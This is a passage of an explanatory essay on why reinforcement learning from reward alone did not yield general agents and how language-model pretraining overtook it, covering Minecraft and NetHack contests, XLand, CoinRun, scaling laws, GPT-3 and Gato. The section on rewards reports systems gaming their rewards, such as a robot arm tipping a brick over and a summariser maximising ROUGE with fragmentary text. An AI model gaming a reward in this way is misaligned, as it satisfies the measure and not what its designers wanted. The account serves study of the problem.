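The scores are not strictly comparable. Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that DeepMind had tested Agent57 under easier conditions, without the random repeats of actions that researchers recommend for Atari. Still, RL could clearly handle exploration in this game. But the methods did not produce one agent that could play many games. Each game got its own training run, so Agent57 is general only in the limited sense that AlphaZero is.

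### Two public contests

Minecraft is a much larger world, made of blocks that the player can dig up and combine into tools. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood for a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third, and then find a diamond deep underground. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) invited teams to train an agent to do this. The organisers supplied over 60 million recorded steps of human play for agents to learn from, but allowed only 8 million steps of practice in the game, about four and a half days at normal speed.

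*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond, although many made progress towards one. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) kept the same task and attributed its difficulty to rare rewards and long time horizons. By the third contest, the organisers had added an easier track that accepted any kind of solution, including hand-written instructions. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) reports that entrants in that track obtained a diamond. The main track still banned hand-programmed behaviour, and the organisers retrained the submitted agents to check that the learning worked.

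The contests were a hard test of sample efficiency. They are weaker evidence of what RL could do with unlimited practice, because the practice they allowed was tiny compared with the thousands of years of play that OpenAI Five had needed.

The NetHack Challenge let teams either train an agent or write a bot by hand, so it compared the two approaches directly. *NetHack* is an old computer game that generates a new dungeon for each playthrough and ends when the character dies. Winning takes many thousands of moves and a lot of knowledge about monsters and objects. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that hand-written bots beat deep RL by a large margin and that no entrant of either kind came close to winning.

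*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the median score of the hand-written bots was more than four times that of the neural agents. The winner, AutoAscend, has strategies for particular situations and follows whichever has the highest priority (*LuckyMera*, 2023). An older bot, BotHack, had won the full game, but mostly through a loophole that later versions of *NetHack* closed.

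Contest teams had far smaller budgets than OpenAI had for Dota, so a larger training run might have closed the gap. Piterbarg and colleagues tested part of this idea. They recorded AutoAscend's games, including which strategy it was using at each moment, and trained networks to imitate it. Their best agent beat the previous neural record for median score by 127% among agents that learned only from recordings, and by 25% among agents that could also practise in the game. But they found that scaling up alone would not be enough to match the best bots. AutoAscend's programmers had read about the game and could write down what they knew, while an RL agent had to die repeatedly to learn that a particular monster is dangerous.

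### XLand

DeepMind's XLand was the most direct attempt to make a general agent through RL. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the Open-Ended Learning Team describes XLand as a simulated three-dimensional world whose landscape, objects, players and goals all vary. A goal is a combination of simple conditions, such as holding a purple cube or standing near a yellow ball while out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives its goal as part of its input, so one network can attempt any goal.

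Most random tasks are either trivial or hopeless for a beginner, so the training program tried out new tasks and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. It also trained agents in generations, with each new generation learning partly by imitating the best agent from the one before. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million tasks over 200 billion steps.

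DeepMind then tested the agents on tasks it had kept out of training, including new generated tasks and human-designed games such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on all the generated test tasks except a handful that were impossible even for a person. They sometimes seemed to experiment, moving objects around until the goal was met. On some new and complex tasks, the agents adapted after 30 minutes of further training, while agents that started from scratch learned nothing.

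This is much better transfer than OpenAI had found with hide-and-seek, and it suggests Sutskever was right that a rich enough set of tasks can produce reusable skills. But earning some reward is a low standard. Every test also used the same simulator, physics, kind of body and vocabulary for goals, so an XLand agent had no way to learn what a booking form is for or how to smelt iron.

DeepMind continued this work with *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), in which an agent learned to solve new problems in a later version of XLand about as quickly as people do. But it turned to pretraining for commercial video games. SIMA 2, the general game-playing agent it announced in November 2025, uses the company's language model Gemini.

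### Diamonds in Minecraft

OpenAI returned to Minecraft with a different source of experience, the enormous number of videos that players post online. The videos show what happened in the game but not which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while recording their keys and mouse movements. With this data they trained a network to work out, from the frames before and after each moment, what the player had done. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network to predict a player's next action from what had happened so far. This is close to how language models learn. (The two lead authors had also led OpenAI's papers on hide-and-seek and the Rubik's cube.)

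After pretraining, the network could chop down trees and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled person about 50 seconds. RL then rewarded it for obtaining the items a player needs on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this training, it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while skilled people typically need more than 20 minutes. An agent trained with the same RL from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to gather wood reliably.

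The success rate is low, but the comparison is unusually clear because the two runs had the same reward and differed in what the network had learned beforehand. It does not show that Minecraft was out of reach for pure RL, and a result seven months later showed that it was not.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment. The model compresses each screen into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imaginary sequences of play generated by the model, so it learns more from each real step, whereas MuZero uses its model to search before each move.

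DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. It used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots, although it trained a new network for each. In Minecraft it trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed.

Several conditions made the task easier. The agent got a reward for each of twelve milestones, such as the first log and the first iron pickaxe, so it did not have to find a diamond before learning anything. The researchers made blocks break faster, because an agent that sometimes acts at random would otherwise keep stopping before a block broke. The agent could also craft an item with a single command, while OpenAI's agent had to drag objects around a menu with the mouse. And 100 million steps is over twelve times the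 MineRL limit. The result is still a success for pure RL on a task that many people had used as an example of its limits.

The same line of research has since moved towards recorded data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of human play and practised entirely inside that model. It then obtained diamonds in the game itself, though in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

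### Computer use by language-model agents

OpenAI continued to pursue the aim of World of Bits. In 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser and other software for its user. Casey Chu, who worked on it, told an interviewer that the project went back to about 2017, and The Decoder reports that the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". An agent of this kind starts from a language model that can already read a web page and roughly predict what people do on one. RL then improves how the agent acts. OpenAI said it had used RL in this way for Operator, the computer-using agent it released in January 2025.

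The most common test has been OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and email. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *OSWorld* (2024), people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human figure, which was measured on the original version.

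Yuan and colleagues released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. On a test like this, an agent that gets nine-tenths of the way through every task would score 90% for partial credit but 0% for full completion, which is the only measure that matters to someone who wants a flight booked.

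## Why did learning from reward alone fall short of general agents?

By the end of 2022 RL had mastered one task after another, but nearly every new task still required another long training run. Alex Irpan, who trained robots at Google Brain, had explained most of the reasons for this in his February 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. He believed in the field and co-wrote the QT-Opt paper on grasping later that year. Even so, when people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. He looked for products that used deep RL and found two, both at Google, one for reducing the power use of data centers and one for designing neural networks.

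Irpan's best-known figure comes from *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil et al., 2017), which combined six improvements to DeepMind's Atari program. He read off its chart that the combined program needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a median score equal to a human's. Most people pick up these games in minutes. He added that 18 million was a good result, since the previous record was 70 million and DeepMind's 2015 program had not reached that score after 200 million.

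### Finding the first reward

An agent that starts from random play learns nothing until it comes across some reward. Suppose a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, with 4 options each time. A random agent gets there about once in

$$4^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

tries, or 1.1 trillion. An agent that already makes each choice correctly 80% of the time succeeds with probability $0.8^{20} \approx 0.0115$, or about once in 87 tries. At 10,000 tries a second, the random agent would wait about three and a half years for its first success and the other less than a hundredth of a second.

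Faster computers hardly help the random agent. Ten times as many tries would cover only about 1.7 more choices, since $\log_4 10 \approx 1.66$. Sutskever hoped in 2017 that hardware would become up to 100,000 times faster, but that speedup would add only about eight choices.

This example is deliberately extreme, because only one sequence works and the agent gets no feedback until it completes it. If every correct choice earned a small reward, the agent would need four guesses per choice on average, or about 80 in total. A bonus for novelty can also help, as it did in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

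Early rewards can also lead an agent into a dead end. Many agents explore by taking an occasional random action, and Hessel and colleagues note that this makes it hard to discover alternative courses of action that extend far into the future. Irpan describes a HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward quickly, that learned to travel on its back. He guessed it had first found that falling forward was better than standing still, and then that a flip earned slightly more. By that point, pushing itself along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. Irpan thought such dead ends were much more common than clever ways of cheating the reward.

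### How much information a reward carries

A game that an agent wins with probability $p$ provides, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information when the result comes in. This is 1 bit when the two sides are equally strong, which is the most that a win or a loss can carry. If the agent wins one game in a thousand, it is about 0.011 bits. Self-play keeps $p$ close to a half, so it gets as much as possible out of each result. But in a long game like Dota 2, that one bit has to cover thousands of decisions.

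A language model gets a correction for every word it predicts. If it gave the right word a probability of one in eight, seeing that word provides $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. At that rate, a 1,000-word article provides 3,000 bits, as many as the results of 3,000 evenly matched games. Irpan quotes a comment by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that "credit assignment / supervision bitrate" is mostly what holds RL back. Credit assignment means working out which actions led to a reward.

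The comparison with text leaves out much of what AlphaGo Zero learned from. The results of the 4.9 million games in its three-day run contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. The network learned much more from the move probabilities its search produced, but a program can only search this way if it has the rules or a good model of them.

A reward can also carry more than one bit. Irpan gives the example of a Google system that used RL to design neural networks and received each finished network's accuracy as its reward. The system could learn from an improvement as small as 70% to 71%, and it produced a leading design after 12,800 attempts instead of millions. Some agents also learn from what they observe, as DreamerV3 does when it predicts the next screen.

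Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a language model learns from an article is that the writer chose "big" over "large", whereas an agent learns from a lost game about its own mistakes at the task it is meant to do. The number of bits explains well why learning from reward alone starts so slowly, but we can't conclude from it that text teaches a system how to act.

### Unfamiliar levels of a familiar game

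Most RL benchmarks tested agents in the same environments they had trained in. Irpan repeated the joke that RL was the only part of machine learning where it was "socially acceptable to train on the test set". A high score could therefore come from either skill or memorizing the environments.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured the difference in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a simple game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator.

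| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

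After training on 100 levels, both agents played those levels almost perfectly but failed a third of new ones. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels before its score on new levels came within two percentage points of its training score. Mazes were harder. Agents trained on 32,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 93% of new ones.

Agents trained on few levels probably generalise poorly because the reward is the same whether they have learned to recognise obstacles or memorised when to jump. Memorising works well enough for 100 levels, but with thousands, a rule about obstacles is easier to store than a separate routine for every level.

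A year later Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. In another experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order every time, much as they do in Atari games, and became competent at the first several. When the researchers then shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, and they called the earlier scores "an illusion of meaningful progress". This is a reason to be suspicious of Atari records, including some of DeepMind's.

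The CoinRun results also contradict part of the comment that Irpan quoted. Karpathy wrote that ResNets, batch normalisation and very deep networks, which had all improved image recognition, "have no power here". In CoinRun, with 500 training levels, the larger network, with the shortcut connections that define a ResNet, solved 80% of new levels, while the small one solved 71%. Batch normalisation raised the score on new levels further.

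CoinRun also requires very little generalisation. A new level has the same coin, controls and kinds of obstacle as the old ones, and an agent trained on two million levels still can't play any other game. A general agent must also handle new tasks. XLand varied the goals too, but within one simulator.

### Rewards that miss the aim

Reward shaping gives an agent points for intermediate steps, but the agent may find an easier way to collect them. Irpan describes a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, who trained a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. An arm that moves at random almost never stacks anything, so they also rewarded it for lifting the red brick, which they measured by the height of the brick's bottom face. In one failed attempt, the policy tipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the brick.

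Another of his cases is a 2017 experiment at Salesforce, where Paulus and colleagues trained a program to summarise news articles. As the reward, they used ROUGE, a standard score that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The program trained this way got the highest ROUGE score, but its summaries weren't good. One, about a racing driver, broke up into fragments such as "In 11 races" and ended on the word "And". Salesforce ended up using a different model.

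Board games avoid the problem of designing a reward because winning is both the reward and the aim. OpenAI's hand-written list of rewards worked in Dota 2 but applied only to that game. A general agent would need either a list like this for every task or one reward that covers them all. Irpan thought rewards might be learned from people instead. He pointed to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues in which a reward based on human ratings was easier to learn from than the hand-coded original.

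### Different results from identical settings

In deep RL, whether an agent learns anything can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the agent's random choices. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, about the simplest task of its kind, and three of the runs failed. The seed usually makes little difference in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

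In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran a standard algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, which gives many chances to find a large gap, so the p-value is not reliable on its own. But many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer, and a gap like this could easily be mistaken for a real improvement.

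Other details mattered just as much. Henderson and colleagues tested three published implementations of the same algorithm on HalfCheetah, with networks of the same size, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. When they gave another algorithm a larger network on a task with a one-legged robot, its score fell from 2,790 to 61. Multiplying every reward by a constant could also change the results, although it doesn't change which policy is best.

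Irpan's explanation is that an RL agent collects its own training data, whereas a supervised network gets the same examples however badly it starts. If the agent happens to do something useful early on, it gets better data and improves further. If it doesn't, it increasingly predicts that nothing it tries will work.

Instability mostly made research slow and expensive. Testing ten settings with five seeds each takes fifty training runs, and a researcher whose agent fails can't easily tell a bug from bad luck. But instability is a weaker explanation for the lack of general agents, since large projects such as OpenAI Five trained successfully despite it.

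### Something out of nothing?

Sutskever claimed in 2017 that self-play gives researchers "something out of nothing". This is nearly true in Go, because every good strategy follows from rules the program already has.

Self-play can turn computing power into skill at anything that follows from the simulator's rules, but it can't supply facts that the simulator leaves out. If two worlds differed only in whether wet glass was slippery or sticky, and the simulator contained no wet glass, agents in both worlds would play the same games and end up with the same network. No amount of training would teach them which was true of their world. Nor could self-play teach them what people mean by a tidy room if the simulator didn't include that information.

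Sutskever could reply that agents would learn those facts after leaving the simulation. But competition only develops abilities that affect who wins, so the agents may leave without any general abilities. A chess program that also learned to negotiate would win no more games, and the skills agents learned in hide-and-seek barely transferred.

An agent may even learn only how to play against its usual opponent, rather than the game in general. Irpan describes a 2017 experiment by Lanctot and colleagues, who trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in five separate runs. Within each pair, the agents learned to approach and shoot each other. Agents matched with opponents from a different run no longer played well, though the runs differed only in their random seed. In Irpan's own work, an agent trained against a perfect opponent in a small mathematical game did worse when its opponent made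 mistakes.

He added that self-play between copies of one agent had been much more reliable than this, probably because both sides improve at the same speed. So Sutskever was right about the method's power inside a game, but a general agent would need a simulator that already contains most of what the agent has to know.

### Did researchers solve these problems?

Two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had made huge advances, "tackling most of the problems raised by Alex". He listed methods that learned from less experience, from recorded data or from human preferences, and agents that could handle unfamiliar conditions. His standard for saying that deep RL works was reliability across random seeds. Some years earlier, training might succeed with a few seeds and fail completely with many others,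 but he thought this was no longer a major issue.

He was largely right about sample efficiency. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a version of DeepMind's Atari program that reached a median of 206% of the human score after 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play. The original had needed 200 million frames to reach 231%. This is a nearly twentyfold reduction in three or four years, although 46 hours is still far longer than a person needs.

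On stability, some of Tessler's own examples count against him. One well-known algorithm had failed completely on a simulated humanoid, and he got it to match the best methods by adjusting its settings. This is good news for the algorithm, but it also means that success depended on tuning. He found the same with the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much an agent cares about later rewards. The agent effectively plans about

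$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

steps ahead, so the usual value of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. A reward 1,000 steps away then counts for $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004% of its value. On one simulated robot, 0.99 was the best setting and higher values made training unstable, while another robot needed a higher value. A general agent needs to plan over both short and long periods. Seeds also still matter in 2026, when *GzDRL* (2026) reports widely spread results from five runs of a simulated hovering task.

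Tessler and Irpan disagree less than their titles suggest. Tessler wrote about whether an agent can reliably learn one task in a simulator, mostly using simulated robots. By that standard, RL had improved a great deal since 2018. His examples of agents that could generalise included OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand, which coped with some changed conditions but had learned only one task.

### Four rival explanations

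One explanation is that the agents lacked a prior. Kurenkov, in his essay for The Gradient, blamed learning from scratch for most of RL's weaknesses, including its need for large amounts of data, its narrowness and its tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions. The exploration example shows how much even a mediocre prior could help. An agent that makes each of the 20 choices correctly half the time succeeds about once in a million tries, which is impractical for a robot arm but easy in a fast simulator. Irpan also listed good priors among the ways deep RL might come to work. He suggested using RL only to fine-tune a system that had already learned by other means, and noted that the first AlphaGo had done this.

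The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's Minecraft experiment, in which only the pretrained agent made real progress, although the rewards were the same. DreamerV3 is evidence against it, because it collected diamonds in Minecraft without pretraining, although milestone rewards made them easier to reach.

More computing power would probably have made many agents better. Irpan doubted that hardware would fix everything but expected it to help, because sample efficiency matters less when experience is easy to generate. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks learned faster in Procgen and did better on new levels, while the smallest almost completely failed to train. But more computing power would not have solved exploration in tasks like the 20-choice example, where 100,000 times as many tries would get an agent only eight choices further, and it would not have given a self-play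 agent any information about wet glass.

A more ambitious defence is that the environments were too simple. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo Zero, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them, so a single goal requires perception, memory and social skill. They argued that AlphaZero had likewise learned openings, tactics and endgames just by trying to win. It learned only specialised abilities because Go is what they called a "simple environment". By their argument, a powerful RL agent in an environment as rich as the natural world should develop general intelligence.

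TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called this claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its supporters repeatedly asserted it without offering specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that reward maximisation fails to explain many of the abilities Silver and colleagues listed, including language, generalisation and imitation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to reducing everything an agent should care about to one number. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that one number can represent a weighted combination of aims. That is true, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and the Lego brick example shows how easily such choices go wrong.

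Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does little to explain why RL fell short. It describes a successful agent, which might use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience that agent would need. A supporter can always blame a failure on an environment that wasn't rich enough.

"Reward Is Enough" also concedes more to the first explanation than its title implies, because it accepts that some agents need a prior, meaning knowledge they have before their first experience. Its example is a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. According to the paper, animals get this innate knowledge from evolution, and artificial agents would get it by design.

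The last explanation is that funding and researchers moved elsewhere before anyone had fully tested the idea, though the loss of funding looks more like a result of disappointing progress than its original cause. The explanation has some support, since OpenAI closed its robotics team and nobody appears to have spent as much on pure RL as laboratories later spent on language models. But Zaremba's main reason for the closure was a lack of data, and DeepMind continued ambitious RL projects afterwards, including XLand.

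Experiments could separate most of these explanations:

- To compare a prior with computing power, researchers could give a pretrained agent and a random one the same task and rewards, then keep increasing the random agent's budget. If it caught up at a budget that someone could afford, computing power was the main obstacle. If it stayed near zero, the prior was.
- To test whether environments were too narrow, they could repeat the CoinRun experiment with different tasks in place of different levels, keeping the algorithm and the amount of training fixed. The agents would then have to face tasks from outside the simulator. A steady rise in their scores as the variety increased would support Silver and colleagues.
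- The funding explanation is the hardest to test, because it depends on what would have happened if laboratories had kept spending. It would gain support if a large pure-RL project now produced an agent that could handle unfamiliar tasks, using methods that researchers already had in 2020.

The lack of a prior is the best single explanation on the evidence so far. It directly accounts for the failures of exploration, and the Minecraft experiment tested it with the reward held constant. The explanation about environments may still be correct in the long run, since evolution produced general intelligence in a rich environment without pretraining on text. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals, so it is weak evidence about what a laboratory could have achieved between 2017 and 2022.

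## How did language-model pretraining take over?

In June 2018, the month OpenAI Five began training, four OpenAI researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, released a much smaller project, the language model now known as GPT-1. It learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books and, after a little further training, set records on a range of language tests. Over the next four years, OpenAI built a model more than a thousand times larger that was also trained to predict the next word, DeepMind trained one network to imitate hundreds of RL agents, and RL became the last stage in training a chatbot.

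### What a network learns by predicting text

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained GPT-1 in two stages. During pretraining, the network adjusts its parameters $\Theta$ to maximise

$$L_1 = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is a token, meaning a word or part of a word, and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can see. The sum is higher when the network gave a high probability to what the writer actually wrote. During fine-tuning, the network then trains briefly on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

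GPT-1, which was pretrained on books, set records on 9 of 12 tasks. It averaged 74.7 on a group of eight tests, while the same kind of network without pretraining averaged 59.9. Both were trained on the same labelled examples, so nearly all of the gap came from pretraining.

Radford and his colleagues suspected that the network learned to do many of these tasks because doing them helped it predict text. To check, they tested the network before fine-tuning. They gave it a sentence expressing an opinion, added the word "very", and compared the probabilities it gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Its scores on tests of this kind rose steadily during pretraining, although nobody had trained it to judge opinions.

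Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, developed this idea with GPT-2. A program for a single task has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general program has to estimate

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

and ordinary language can express all three parts. Web pages are full of tasks that come with their answers. The researchers found sentences in GPT-2's training data that quote a French phrase and then give it in English. A network predicting what comes after "which translates as" will do better if it can translate.

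Text also contains facts that a game simulator leaves out, such as that wet glass is slippery. People have written about dropping wet glasses, and a network that has learned this fact will predict those sentences better. A network can predict Go moves perfectly without knowing anything about the world outside the board. This difference is probably the main reason pretraining on text transfers so much better than playing one game.

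GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems on a reading-comprehension test without using the test's 127,000 training examples. Even with 1.5 billion parameters, it was too small to fit its training data fully, so a larger network was an obvious next step.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much a larger network would help. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens and recorded the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. When they divided computing power well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

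$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, raising the typical probability of the correct token from 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power.

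The returns from scaling language models were poor but predictable. A laboratory could train several small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. With ten times as much computing power, it was best to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data. For a given model size, the number and width of the layers hardly mattered. In RL, where results depended heavily on the random seed, a small run was a much poorer guide to a large one.

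The law describes loss, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. The law is also only a fit to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models because the slope can change from one experimental setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, because their recipe added data too slowly.

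In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in favour of smaller models trained on more text. They modelled the loss as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, they then looked for the $N$ and $D$ that give the lowest loss for a fixed budget, using the approximation that training takes $6ND$ operations.

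### GPT-3 and tasks given in the prompt

GPT-3 tested the scaling law well beyond the range in which OpenAI had measured it. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of computing power with only small deviations.

More surprisingly, GPT-3 could often do a task without fine-tuning. A user writes an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the text while its parameters stay the same. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. They tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. The table compares how accurately GPT-3 and T5 answered factual questions without looking anything up. This version of T5 had 11 billion parameters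 and was given extra pretraining and fine-tuning for question answering.

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, many examples | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6% |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the specialised model without being shown any examples. It did worse on the other two tests and was also weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A bug had left some test questions in its training data. Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most tests, and they marked or dropped the results it might have inflated.

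A model's ability to use examples depended on its size. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points to 86.4%, while the previous record was 68.0%. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training data. Recognising tasks would be a weaker kind of generality than learning them, but still more than AlphaZero's chess network had.

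GPT-3 could attempt almost any short written task, while OpenAI Five could only play a restricted version of Dota 2, and a bigger compute budget does not explain this difference in generality. By the $6ND$ approximation, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Updating OpenAI Five's network took about 770, but this was only 30% of that project's compute, so the two projects probably used roughly similar amounts.

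GPT-3 was not efficient with data either. Its training text was about 210 billion words, which would take a person about 1,600 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The advantage of pretraining is that a laboratory trains a model once and can then use it for many tasks, whereas pure RL usually had to start again for each one.

### Agents trained like language models

Some RL researchers soon borrowed the method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, worked on offline RL, in which an agent learns from recorded experience without practising in the environment. They wrote each recording as a sequence

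$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

where $s_t$ is what the agent observed, $a_t$ is its action and $\hat R_t$ is the total reward it went on to collect from that point. A transformer, the type of network used in the GPT models, learns to predict each action from what comes before it.

The user first enters a desired total. If the recordings include some games that ended with 20 points and others that ended with 90, entering 90 makes the network predict what a player on the way to 90 points would do. The network needs no value estimates or search. It matched or beat the best model-free offline RL methods on Atari games and several other tasks.

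The Decision Transformer's central limitation, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that it struggles with trajectory stitching, which means combining parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording shows a good route from a house to a bridge and then a wrong turn, while another shows a bad route to the bridge and then a good one to the goal. A method that learns the value of being at the bridge can join the two good halves. A Decision Transformer has no direct way to do this, because it imitates recordings according to how they turned out. Later versions try to fix this problem. One from 2022 added further training by practice in the environment, according to *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023).

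Decision Transformer still trained a separate network for each task. DeepMind's Gato used one network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned all the data into tokens, cutting images into small squares and rounding each joint movement to one of 1,024 values. The network learned to predict the text and the actions, but not the images or other observations.

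Gato was trained without RL, but it depended on the single-task RL that it seemed to replace. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind first trained specialist RL agents and recorded their play. Gato then learned to imitate the recordings that scored at least 80% as well as the specialist's best sustained performance.

DeepMind scored Gato on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On Atari, it reached the human average in 23 games. A network of the same size trained only on the 51 Atari games did so in 44 games, so learning hundreds of other tasks made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap. They had kept Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time.

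A general agent should also use what it already knows to learn new tasks faster. To test this, the researchers removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned several smaller versions of Gato on a few demonstrations of each task.

| New task | Did pretraining help? |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Yes with control data, and most with all the data. Text and images alone did not help. |
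| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Yes with control data, and slightly more with all the data. Text and images alone made it worse. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Yes, but data from similar mazes was enough. Text and images alone also helped. |
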